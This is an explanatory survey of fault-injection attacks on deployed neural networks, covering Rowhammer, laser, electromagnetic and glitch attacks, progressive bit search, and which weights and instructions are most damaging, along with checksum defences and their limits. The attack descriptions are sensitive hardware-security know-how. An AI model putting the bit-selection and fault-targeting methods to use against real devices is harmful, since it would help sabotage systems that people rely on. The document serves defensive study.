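# Combining computational error detection with weight protection against fault attacks on deployed neural networks

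## What is a fault attack on a deployed neural network?

A fault attack deliberately disturbs the hardware running a program to cause errors in the program's data or instructions. The idea comes from cryptography, where a 1997 theoretical result showed that hardware faults can compromise encrypted systems, as Liu, Wang and colleagues recount in *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field. According to *DeepBaR* (2024), a paper on fault attacks against network layers, attacks on neural networks were first proposed in 2017 and first carried out in practice, with a laser, in 2018.

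A neural network is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. The constants in the chain, called parameters, come from training. After training, the developer copies the parameters onto a device, which computes an answer for each new input, a process called inference. A fault attack can make such a deployed network give a wrong answer even if the program, parameters and input are all correct when the device starts.

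### One inference on a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a small processor with its memory on the same chip. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) uses the STM32H743 as an example of a powerful one. This chip has 2 MB of flash, which keeps its contents without power, and 512 KB of SRAM, the fast working memory. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) explains that the network's weights (the parameters that multiply inputs) are stored in flash as part of the program file, while intermediate results are stored in SRAM. Larger devices and servers usually load the weights into DRAM, a denser memory on separate chips.

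*CMSIS-NN* (Lai, Suda and Chandra, 2018) describes a library of inference routines for Arm microcontrollers and reports its running time on a network that sorts small colour images into ten classes. The network has three convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, and one fully connected layer, which combines the results. Its weights take up 87 KB. Classifying one image takes about 25 million operations and 99 milliseconds.

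Within a layer, the processor reads a weight and the matching input value, multiplies them, and adds the product to a running total called the accumulator. Weights and inputs have 8 bits each, but the accumulator has 32 because it must hold the sum of many products. In the second convolution layer of this network, each output is a sum of 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 products. Each output channel also has a bias, a constant added to the sum. The Arm library starts the accumulator at the bias, while other implementations add the bias at the end.

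The processor then scales the total back down to 8 bits and applies the activation function, a non-linear step without which all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. ReLU, the most common activation function, turns negative values into zero, which the Arm routine does by checking the sign bit. Sigmoid and tanh map any value into a fixed range. Their exponentials are slow to compute on such chips, so the library looks up the results in a table. The outputs go to SRAM and become the next layer's inputs. The last layer produces ten numbers, one per class, and the program picks the largest. A fault changes the answer only if it changes which number is largest, so many faults have no visible effect.

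### Eight-bit weights and 32-bit biases

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. To save memory and time, developers then quantise the network, which means that they store each weight as a small integer with a shared scale factor. The scheme that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) set out in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* relates a stored integer *q* to a real value *r* by

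*r* = *S* (*q* − *Z*)

where *S* is the scale and *Z* the integer that stands for zero. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which builds on that scheme, fixes *Z* at 0 for weights and keeps *q* between −127 and 127. The byte is in two's complement: its lowest seven bits count 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, the sign bit, counts −128.

With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 is stored as the integer 5, or 00000101. If the lowest bit flips, the byte becomes 00000100, which is 4, and the weight falls to 0.04. If the sign bit flips, the byte becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight becomes −1.23. With an input value of 100, the first flip changes the accumulator by 100 and the second changes it by 12,800.

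Even the worse flip moves the weight by only 128 steps, the most that any single flip in a byte can do. Floating-point numbers have no such limit, because some of their bits encode an exponent. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) placed the weights of four image classifiers on a memory chip, disturbed the chip with one electromagnetic pulse, read the weights back and ran the damaged networks on a separate computer. The pulse changed 6 to 8 per cent of the bits on average, whatever the number format. In one block of 32-bit floating-point weights, values that had been between −1.04 and 0.76 reached magnitudes of about 10³⁸. The floating-point networks lost nearly all their accuracy, while networks with 8-bit weights generally kept much more of theirs.

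Some values in a quantised network have more than 8 bits, however. Jacob and colleagues store biases as 32-bit integers on the accumulator's own scale, so that the processor can add them without conversion. They note that each bias enters many outputs, so a rounding error in it would shift all of them in the same direction. Biases are a tiny fraction of the parameters, so the extra width adds little storage. The scheme can also use a 32-bit integer, plus a bit shift, for the factor that scales the accumulator back down, which is the weight scale times the input scale divided by the output scale. An error in this factor distorts every output that uses it. Small groups of parameters that stay at 32 bits, such as the biases, are the network's high-precision tensors.

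The wide format removes the limit on damage. In the 800-product layer above, the products add up to at most about 26 million under the scheme of Jacob and colleagues. Flipping the second-highest bit of a 32-bit bias changes the total by 2³⁰, which is more than a billion. The scaled-down result then sticks at one end of its range at every position in that channel. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference on ResNet18, a common image classifier. One random flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in the quantised weights did not lower it.

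### How attackers cause faults

Rowhammer is the only method that works entirely through software. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly activating one row makes neighbouring rows leak charge faster, which flips some of their bits. The attacker has to run code on the same machine as the network but doesn't need physical access. Only a few scattered cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip, so the attacker must also get the victim's data onto those cells. Many microcontrollers have no DRAM, and on some boards external memory of any kind is optional. Microcontrollers also tend to run a single program with no operating system, as *vMCU* (2024) notes, which leaves no place for a hostile second program. Physical methods therefore matter more for the smallest devices.

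An electromagnetic attack uses a coil held close to the chip. A short current pulse through the coil induces stray currents in the circuits underneath. The attacker has to get near the device but doesn't need to open the package or make contact. The effect is local, but not precise enough to target a single bit. Liu and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at $4,000 to over $10,000. The faults can be very repeatable. Breier and colleagues found that a pulse at the same position corrupted the same addresses across several days of testing.

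Lasers give an attacker the finest control but require the most intrusive access, since the attacker must open the chip's package to let the light in. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, aimed a laser at the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller while the processor was reading from it. By moving the laser spot, they could choose which single bit of the word was read as 1 instead of 0. They could not force a 1 to 0, and the data stored in flash did not change. Laser set-ups cost from about $500 for an improvised one to more than $50,000.

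Voltage and clock glitches exploit timing. A digital circuit must finish each small computation before the next clock tick. A brief dip in the supply voltage slows the signals, and an early tick leaves them less time, so either may cause the circuit to store a result that has not settled. Because the disturbance reaches the whole chip, the attacker can control its timing better than its location. The attacker generally needs a physical connection to the board, but the tools cost as little as 50 dollars. *DeepBaR* also describes two attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, that cause such faults remotely by misusing software power management on some Arm processors.

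All three physical methods have worked on embedded networks. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists 17 earlier attacks, of which seven used lasers, six used glitches and five used electromagnetic pulses, with one study using two of these methods. In the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, about 1 or 2 per cent of attempts succeeded with glitches and pulses, and nearly 100 per cent with lasers. But a low success rate gives little protection if the device lets the attacker keep trying. At a thousand attempts a minute, an attack with a 0.1 per cent success rate takes one minute on average to succeed.

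### Fault models

Nobody can test a defence against every possible pulse or glitch. Researchers test it against a fault model, a stated assumption about what a fault does. Four recur in this literature:

- A bit flip changes one bit to its opposite. Some methods only set bits to 1 or only reset them to 0, as with the laser on flash.
- A stuck-at fault fixes a bit or a signal at 0 or at 1, whatever the circuit tries to write there.
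- A random-value fault replaces a byte or a word with an unpredictable one. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on extracting networks by means of faults, treats this as a relaxed assumption and the precise bit flip as the most demanding one.
- An instruction skip makes the processor pass over one instruction as if it were not there. Clock glitches, voltage glitches and lasers have all produced it, according to *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014).

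An instruction skip can corrupt a result without changing any parameters. For example, if the processor skips a particular jump inside the ReLU routine, the output is zero for any input.

Faults also differ in how long they last. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking activation functions at runtime, separates transient faults, which do not recur, from permanent ones, which come from physical damage or wear. It classes a flipped memory bit as transient. That label can mislead a defender, because the disturbance ends at once but the wrong bit stays in memory and corrupts every inference until something rewrites it. A laser fault during a flash read is transient in a stricter sense, because the processor receives a wrong weight once and the stored weight remains correct. A later scan of the stored weights can therefore detect the flipped bit but not the laser fault.

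Faults also differ in whether an attacker chooses their location. Cosmic rays and ageing hardware cause faults at random, and a quantised network tolerates most random flips well. In the convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied, the 8-bit tensors hold up to 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits, so a random flip nearly always lands in one of them, where it does little harm. An attacker who chooses the bits can do much more damage. Dumont and colleagues report a case in which 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Attacks that change chosen bits of the stored parameters are called bit-flip attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows how a defence works and places faults to avoid it, is even harder to defend against. Test results under random faults do not apply to either kind of attacker.

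### Judging a defence

Detection means noticing that a fault has occurred, after which the device can repeat the computation, reload the weights or stop. Correction means restoring the right value. Coverage is the share of faults of a stated kind that a defence detects or corrects, so a coverage figure means little without the fault model. For example, a parity bit can be added to each byte to record whether its number of ones is odd or even. This gives 100 per cent coverage of single flips within the byte but zero coverage of double flips, because two flips leave the parity unchanged.

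A false alarm is a report of an error when no fault has occurred. Integer sums are exact, so a check on them can require equality without raising false alarms. Checks that compare two approximations of sigmoid or tanh must allow some tolerance. If it is too tight, correct results raise false alarms, and if it is too loose, small faults go undetected. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up. The ten-class network above handles ten images a second, so one false alarm per million images would mean roughly one a day.

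Overhead is the extra time, memory, chip area or energy that a defence uses. Running every inference twice and comparing the answers would catch many transient faults, but it would increase the time per inference from 99 milliseconds to about 198. It would also miss an altered weight in memory, since both runs would read the same wrong value.

Most low-overhead defences fall into two families. Computational error detection checks at runtime whether a result satisfies a relation that holds for all correct results. Weight protection detects or repairs changes to stored parameters. Using both is useful because each can miss faults that the other is designed to catch. If a weight has changed in memory, the processor can still do the arithmetic correctly with the wrong value, so a check on the arithmetic passes unless its reference value comes from the original weights. A check on the weights,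 in turn, doesn't detect a skipped instruction, because the stored weights are unchanged.

Ahmadi and colleagues write in the abstract of *MAED* that their activation checks, combined with weight protection, provide "a robust solution for mitigating fault attacks" in embedded networks. They did not test the combination. Whether the claim holds depends on the faults that both defenses could miss: a weight that is wrong for a single read, a bias that the weight protection leaves out, or a skipped instruction in a step that no runtime check covers.

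## Which parts of a running network have fault attacks hit?

Researchers have caused faults in stored weights, in weights moving from memory to the processor, in activation functions and in the instructions that run a layer's loops. No single check covers all of these. The strength of the evidence also varies, because some experiments disturbed real chips while others changed numbers in software, where the experimenter can alter any bit.

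### Stored weights

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes the attack mentioned above, in which 13 flips ruined an image classifier. The paper introduced progressive bit search, a procedure for finding the few bits whose flips do the most damage. The attacker needs the network's weights and a small batch of sample inputs, but not the training data. Running the batch gives the loss, a number that rises as the network's outputs move away from its normal ones. The attacker then ranks the bits by how strongly each affects the loss. In the two's complement format described earlier, bit *i* contributes 2ⁱ*S* to a weight with scale *S*, or −128*S* if it is the sign bit. The slope of the loss with respect to a bit is the slope with respect to its weight, multiplied by that contribution, so the high bits of influential weights rank highest.

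In each round of the search, the attacker goes through the layers one by one, flips the top-ranked bit in each, records the new loss and restores the bit. The attacker then permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most. The next round starts from the damaged network, and the search stops when the network does no better than guessing.

The attack needs few rounds. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes where guessing scores 0.1 per cent, the median number of flips needed over five runs was 17 for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet18, 11 for ResNet34, and 11 for ResNet50, which has 204 million weight bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, ResNet20 failed after 7 to 17 flips. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 gave no clear protection. In ResNet18, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

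Which layer an attack hits matters as much as which bit it flips. When Rakin and colleagues confined the search to the first layer of the VGG16 network, 20 flips reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10 per cent, the level of chance. The same number of flips in the last layer left accuracy at 85 per cent. They attribute the difference to early errors growing as they pass through later layers, but caution that this may not hold for every architecture.

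All of these flips were simulated. A year later, *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) produced real flips with Rowhammer. Its search could use only bits that were stored in weak DRAM cells and would flip in the required direction. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced the accuracy of 12 network architectures, trained on four image or speech datasets, to the level of random guessing. The attack took minutes. It had to be precise, because extra flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage.

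*DeepHammer* makes strong assumptions. The attacker must run a program on the same machine, as in any Rowhammer attack, and must also know the weights and be able to read the file that holds them. The flips generally disappear when the machine restarts.

An electromagnetic pulse is far less selective. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier and colleagues used a 4 MB SRAM chip to expose each network's weights in 4 MB blocks, with one pulse per block, which produced 352 damaged networks. Each pulse changed about 2.5 million bits on average in a block of 8-bit weights. A weight protection scheme may face a dozen carefully chosen errors or millions of indiscriminate ones.

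The collapse of the 32-bit floating-point networks, mentioned earlier, happened wherever the pulse landed. Besides the huge values, about 1.3 per cent of the weights in each block turned into a special code for "not a number", which spoils every sum it enters. With 16-bit floating point, the share was only 0.1 per cent, but the three ResNets still collapsed. VGG11 kept 63 per cent accuracy when the pulse hit its last block. For the integer formats, the position of the block decided the outcome, as these ImageNet accuracies show:

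| Network | Weight format | No fault | First block hit | Middle block hit | Last block hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 8-bit | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet34 | 8-bit | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet50 | 8-bit | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet50 | 4-bit | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG11 | 8-bit | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG11 | 4-bit | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

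The advantage of 8-bit weights therefore did not extend to the first layers, where a pulse made every integer network in the table fail completely. VGG11 survived hits in the middle because one of its layers takes up about 98 MB, so a single pulse altered only about 0.6 per cent of that layer's weights. Networks on microcontrollers have no layers that large. The whole 87 KB network from the previous section would fit into a single block many times over.

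In a 2025 experiment by Goswami and colleagues, which Breier and colleagues cite, pulses during weight loading corrupted 8-bit weights in the memory of a small embedded platform. Lightweight networks lost up to 40 per cent of their accuracy. The experiment covered only faults in storage, and the memory chip had no error correction.

### Weights on their way to the processor

*DeepHammer* ran on an Intel desktop processor with DRAM, whereas microcontrollers read their weights from flash. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) adapted the bit-flip attack to a Cortex-M3, a 32-bit Arm microcontroller with 128 KB of flash. As in the earlier laser work, a shot during a read could change a 0 to a 1 in the data, while the flash kept the correct value.

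Their tiny network, with ten hidden neurons and 620 parameters, recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, with 92 per cent accuracy. The chip's flash memory stores four 8-bit weights in each 32-bit word, and a laser spot in a fixed position affects the same bit of every word, so one spot could reach only a quarter of the weights during an inference.

The team changed progressive bit search to respect these limits by leaving out bits that are already 1 and bits that the laser cannot reach from its current position. The modified search picked the sign bit of the second weight in each word. Five faults in an inference then reduced accuracy to 39 per cent, and ten reduced it to 25 per cent. Further faults did not lower it any more. The measured accuracies closely matched the simulated ones. When the team instead fired at every weight as the processor loaded it, the largest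 drop took 25 faults.

A scan of the flash cannot detect a fault in a single read, and a check on the arithmetic may miss it too. But the attacker has to repeat the fault in every inference, because it affects only that read.

The experiment assumed a very capable attacker. The team had opened the chip's package, knew every weight and had added a signal to the program to time the laser. Dumont and colleagues argue that bigger networks would not stop the attack and that working out how a more complex chip arranges its flash memory is the harder task. They note that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used physical faults to test the specialised defences against bit-flip attacks.

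### Activation functions

The first physical attack on a neural network targeted activation functions rather than the weights or the sums. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) aimed a laser at an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on Arduino Uno boards, while it calculated an activation function in a network with 12 hidden neurons. They injected one fault per trial. By varying the timing, they could make the processor skip individual instructions, and they found a damaging skip in each of three activation functions.

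In ReLU, the skipped instruction was the jump described in the previous section, and the output became zero. In sigmoid, it was the one that reverses the sign of the input. The correct function is

*σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Without the sign change, the processor computes 1 / (1 + e^*x*), which equals 1 − *σ*(*x*), so a neuron that should output 0.95 outputs 0.05. The same fault in tanh turns an output *y* into −*y*. Each function can produce these wrong values for other inputs, so a check that only tests whether the output is in the permitted range would accept them.

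The laser attack worked less well on softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. The chip returned either nothing or invalid values. Clock glitches have since worked better. Hommes and colleagues describe two experiments, one from 2022 on an 8-bit chip and one from 2025 on a Cortex-M4, in which glitches cut short a loop in the output layer. The network then assigned every input to the first class.

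Breier and colleagues simulated activation faults in larger networks. They trained digit classifiers that had four hidden layers, with 15 to 80 neurons in the last, and applied 5 or 15 faults to random neurons in that last layer. To make a network misclassify more than half of its inputs, an attacker had to fault at least half of the layer's neurons if they used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. By that rule, 15 faults are enough for a layer of about 30 sigmoid neurons or 20 ReLU neurons.

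*DeepLaser* is therefore strong evidence that an attacker can corrupt one activation, but weaker evidence that such attacks threaten networks of realistic size. The study did not inject 5 or 15 faults into a chip during one inference, which would require each fault to hit the right instruction for a different neuron.

### Loops, biases and arithmetic

Some instructions affect far more than one neuron. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used both electromagnetic pulses and a laser to make a Cortex-M4 skip single instructions. The chip ran an 8-bit network with 70,914 parameters that sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes. Without faults, it classified 77 of the 100 test images correctly.

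The first target was the loop that applies the first layer's 32 filters. If the processor skips the jump back to the start of the loop, it exits without computing the remaining filters. In simulation, exiting at the 17th filter or later reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the earlier filters extract most of the useful features. Exiting at the first filter lowered accuracy to chance level, and a laser shot confirmed this on the chip. The electromagnetic results followed the simulated curve closely, except at two filters where the pulse tended to crash the board.

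An early exit also made the network repeat its previous answer when the processor skipped nearly the whole layer. The layer's results stay in working memory between inferences, so the processor carried on with the results for the previous image. Gaine and colleagues give the example of a device that authenticates people, where an intruder who follows an authorised person could get that person's result. The weights are intact and the leftover values are correct for the previous image, so a runtime check would detect the fault only if it tied the layer's output to its current input. The team recommends clearing the memory between inferences, and notes that the shorter running time could also reveal the attack.

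The second target was the instruction that sets up a neuron's bias in the first fully connected layer. The fault replaced the bias with another number, such as a memory address. A single fault reduced accuracy from 77 per cent to between 26 and 41 per cent with the laser, and to between 35 and 56 per cent with electromagnetic pulses, depending on which of four neurons it hit. It also skewed the output towards particular classes. When the fault hit the first neuron, the network classified about half of the images as "T-shirt". The bias stored in flash remained correct throughout. In simulation, resetting the bias whenever the neuron's output left the range from −2,048 to 2,048 restored the original accuracy.

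Faults in ReLU did less damage. The team skipped the instructions that set negative values to zero, so those values passed through unchanged. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent with the laser and 61 per cent with electromagnetic pulses, which also forced some positive values to zero. A correct ReLU never outputs a negative value, so a simple sign check would reveal these negative outputs, but not the faults in *DeepLaser*.

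These results depend on how the software arranges its loops. The team used NNoM, an open-source library, and had its source code, and the program sent a signal to time each pulse. When they simulated the Arm library from the previous section instead, the effect was different but no less serious. Skipping one instruction in the first layer made the network classify 98 of 100 images as "T-shirt".

Faults can also strike the multiplications and additions. Hommes and colleagues list clock-glitch attacks from 2020 that corrupted the multiply-and-add circuits of an FPGA (a chip with configurable circuits) during convolution. Their own attack altered the result of the Cortex-M4's combined multiply-and-add instruction. They also cite a Rowhammer attack that flipped one bit in a machine-learning library's code, which reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

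### A commercial accelerator

On the microcontrollers, the experimenters knew which instruction or memory cell they were hitting, which is rarely possible with commercial products. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, for example, is a USB device with a specialised chip for running neural networks. A host computer loads a network onto the stick, sends it images and receives the answers. The chip's layout is not public, and the device has no documented way to read its internal state.

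Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) reported the first fault attack on this device in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. They removed the plastic case, left the chip's package closed and applied bursts of electromagnetic pulses while the stick ran a small digit classifier. After a search of 10 million injections, they repeated the promising settings. Of the repeated injections, 21 per cent caused a wrong classification, 32 per cent caused a system error and 47 per cent had no effect.

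The wrong classifications had two patterns. In one, a few values in the first fully connected layer jumped to near 2,047; a value of −1.5, for example, became 2,046. In the other, many outputs of the second convolution layer's ReLU shifted by about 1 on average. A limit on the size of values would easily catch the first pattern, but the second consists of ordinary-looking numbers. Small errors in around 300 values of the first convolution layer did not change the classification.

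The follow-up study, *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026), used larger networks and only one pulse per trial. It tested ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG11, with 512 ImageNet photographs in each trial. Each network had 256 trials with the pulse one second after inference started and another 256 with the pulse one second before inference started.

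Between 18 and 31 per cent of the pulses cut accuracy to below 5 per cent. The stick then kept returning wrong answers, with no error message, until the host reloaded the network, which fixed every case. Another 12 to 40 per cent of the pulses made the stick hang or fail, which a host can easily notice. VGG11 also lost some accuracy in 16 to 23 per cent of trials, while the two ResNets rarely did.

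The pulses before inference matter most for weight protection. They hit an idle stick with its network already loaded and caused collapses at similar rates. A check that runs only during loading would have passed in all of these cases.

It is unclear, however, whether a later check of the weights would have caught them, because Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulse had damaged the weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's configuration, such as its scaling factors. The stick's software cannot read the weights back, so its owner could not compare them with the originals either. The team suggests classifying a known image from time to time and reloading the network if the answer changes. This would detect a collapse only if it changed the answer for that image.

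The rates also apply only to one favourable spot on one device. The team found that spot through about 16,000 search trials. When they placed the probe at random and pulsed before inference, only 3 of 2,750 attempts caused a collapse. They had no second device to test and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison.

### The evidence by location

A defence that inspects stored weights can respond only where the last column says "yes".

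| Where the fault lands | Source | Device and method | Evidence | Stored weights changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Rakin and colleagues | None; flips in software | Simulation | Yes |
| Stored weights | Yao and colleagues | Computer with DRAM; Rowhammer | Physical | Yes |
| Stored weights | Breier and colleagues (2026) | SRAM chip; electromagnetic pulse | Physical fault, inference on another machine | Yes |
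| Weights during a flash read | Dumont and colleagues (2023) | Cortex-M3; laser | Physical | No |
| One activation function | Breier and colleagues (2018) | ATmega328P; laser | Physical | No |
| 5 or 15 activation functions | Breier and colleagues (2018) | None; faults in software | Simulation | No |
| Convolution loop, bias set-up, ReLU | Gaine and colleagues | Cortex-M4; electromagnetic pulse and laser | Physical, with matching simulations | No |
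| Multiply-and-add instruction | Hommes and colleagues | Cortex-M4; electromagnetic pulse and voltage glitch | Physical | No |
| Values in fully connected and ReLU layers | Bhasin and colleagues | Neural Compute Stick 2; electromagnetic pulses | Physical | Unknown |
| Loaded weights, instructions or configuration | Kučerák and colleagues | Neural Compute Stick 2; electromagnetic pulse | Physical | Unknown |

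## How does a checksum verify matrix multiplication and convolution?

Many of the faults described above corrupt the arithmetic but leave the stored weights intact. A checksum can detect many of them with far less computation than running every layer twice, because regrouping the terms of a sum does not change the total.

### The identity

A fully connected layer multiplies a weight matrix *W* by an input vector *x* to give an output vector *y* = *Wx*. Adding up the outputs adds up every weight multiplied by its input. The same total results from adding up each column of *W* first and then multiplying each column sum by its input. With **1**ᵀ standing for a row of ones,

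**1**ᵀ*y* = (**1**ᵀ*W*)*x*

If *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *x* = [5, 6], the outputs are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 56. The column sums of *W* are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56.

If a fault turns the 17 into 19, the outputs add up to 58 and the check fails. If a second fault also turns the 39 into 37, the total is 56 again and the check passes, although both outputs are wrong. In exact arithmetic, the plain sum detects any set of errors that does not add up to zero, including any error confined to one output.

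A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs needs 100,000 multiplications, and the check needs 1,000, plus additions. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) explains that the weights stay the same from one inference to the next, so the developer can compute the column sums once, before deployment. Because these sums come from the original weights, the check can also reveal a weight that has changed since then.

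The idea, which engineers call algorithm-based fault tolerance, goes back to a 1984 paper on matrix multiplication by Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham. They checked the sum of every row and every column of the product. A single wrong entry makes one row and one column fail, which gives its location. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how to locate an error in a single row of outputs using a second sum, which multiplies each output by its position. In the example, this weighted sum should be 17 + 2 × 39 = 95. If the 39 becomes 41, the plain sum is off by 2 and the weighted sum by 4. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, so the second output is wrong, and subtracting the plain sum's error of 2 corrects it. The repair fails if more than one output is wrong.

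Extra sums catch more errors, but not all of them. The position-weighted sum would detect the pair of errors that the plain sum missed, since 19 + 2 × 37 = 93. But errors of 1, −2 and 1 in three neighbouring outputs leave both sums unchanged. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example of an error that row and column sums both miss. The correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a fault swaps its two columns. The rows still sum to 11 and 13, and both columns still sum to 12. Ji and colleagues note that memory-addressing faults commonly cause such swaps. An *n* × *n* product has *n*² entries but only 2*n* row and column sums, so infinitely many wrong products pass every check.

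### An extra filter for convolution

Convolution also consists of products and sums, so the same identity holds. Adding up all of a layer's filters, weight by weight, gives one extra filter. At each position in the image, the extra filter's output must equal the sum of the other filters' outputs. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) adapted this check to 8-bit networks on NVIDIA's GPUs.

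They studied two versions in detail. The extra-filter check runs the additional filter alongside the others. The single-total check also sums the input values that each filter weight multiplies as the filter slides across the image, then multiplies the two sets of sums to predict the total of the layer's entire output. The extra-filter check misses an input that has changed in memory, because both sides of the comparison use the same wrong value. The single-total check can detect the change if it happens after the device has summed the inputs.

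Adding 64 weights of 8 bits each can produce a 14-bit sum, which does not fit into an 8-bit filter. The extra-filter check therefore splits each sum into 8-bit pieces, runs up to four extra filters and recombines their outputs by shifting. The output totals need up to 64 bits.

A second difficulty is that fast GPU libraries run convolution, rescaling, bias and activation as one fused step, so the 32-bit sums never reach memory. The identity applies only to those sums, so the check must run inside the fused step, before the rescaling. Splitting the step would write the sums to memory, but they take up four times as much space as the 8-bit outputs.

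The single-total check added an estimated 6 to 23 per cent to the running time of three image classifiers on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer with a GPU. The library's fused routine could not be modified, so the extra work was timed separately and added to the routine's normal running time. The extra-filter check took longer because the library processes filters in blocks, and eight additional filters could double the time for a layer. The extra filters added 42 per cent to the running time in VGG16, but only 2 or 10 per cent when the developer had already removed less useful filters.

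To test detection, Hari and colleagues flipped single bits in one layer of ResNet18, with every weight and input set to 1. The single-total check detected all the flips. The extra-filter check detected those in filters and outputs but none in inputs. These results follow from the algebra, because a single error has no other error to cancel it. A harder test exposed a GPU to a particle beam while it ran convolutions. The single-total check caught every wrong output, but the extra-filter check missed some, apparently because of corrupted inputs. However, the beam caused errors at random, so this test did not include errors deliberately chosen to cancel.

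### Later designs

Since 2020, researchers have reduced the overhead of the checks and extended them to other kinds of network. *FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) introduced checksums that work with any convolution algorithm and can correct some errors, with an overhead of 4 to 8 per cent on a supercomputer. Kosaian and Rashmi noticed that many layers leave a GPU's arithmetic units idle while it waits for data. In their method, each thread checks its own part of the product in those layers, and the other layers keep a single check for the whole product. Choosing the faster check for each layer reduced the overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3.

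*Error Checking for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Filippas and Dimitrakopoulos, 2024) built the check into an 8-bit accelerator design. The checking circuits took up about 5 per cent of the area of a small array and 1.1 per cent of a large one. In simulations with one random bit flip per run, the check detected 74 to 81 per cent of the flips. It missed another 12 to 21 per cent although the checker was working properly, and many of these had hit values that the computation did not use. In a further 3 to 4 per cent of runs, an error went unreported because of a fault in the checker, and about 2.5 per cent of runs gave a false alarm.

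Large language models have different layers, but most of their computation is still matrix multiplication. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) extends the checksum identity to attention, which relates the words of a text to each other, by treating the output of softmax as one of the two matrices. *FT-Transformer* (2025) replaces one wide sum with several sums over smaller groups of values. At a rate of one bit error per ten million, this raised coverage from 48 to 92.5 per cent, with an average overhead of 10.5 per cent. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies checksums only to selected layers, because reading the extra data slows models that already spend most of their time on memory access.

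None of these figures comes from a microcontroller. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026), which concerns small devices with configurable circuits, warns that computing and comparing the sums may take longer than a time-critical application allows. However, the check may add few multiplications. In a layer with 32 filters, such as the one that Gaine and colleagues attacked, a filter sum needs up to 13 bits, so it can be split into two 8-bit pieces. Treating these as two extra filters would add about 6 per cent to the layer's multiplications, not counting the work of adding up the outputs.

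### Why floating point needs a tolerance

A check on integer sums can test for exact equality, because the order of additions does not affect the result as long as the totals have enough bits. It can therefore detect even an error of 1 in a single output of an 8-bit network.

Floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The two sides of the checksum add the same terms in different orders, so they usually differ slightly even without a fault. The check therefore has to ignore differences below a threshold, and any error that shifts the sum by less than the threshold goes undetected.

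The classical threshold is the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the relative rounding error of the number format. The rule is valid only if this product is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026) points out in *Calibrating the Checksum* that the product is about 32 for 4,096 terms in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, so the rule gives no usable threshold in that case.

Gao and colleagues calculate a threshold from the average, largest and smallest values in each row of the two matrices. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each setting they tested. The true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a system that checks four layers for each of ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every 14 minutes.

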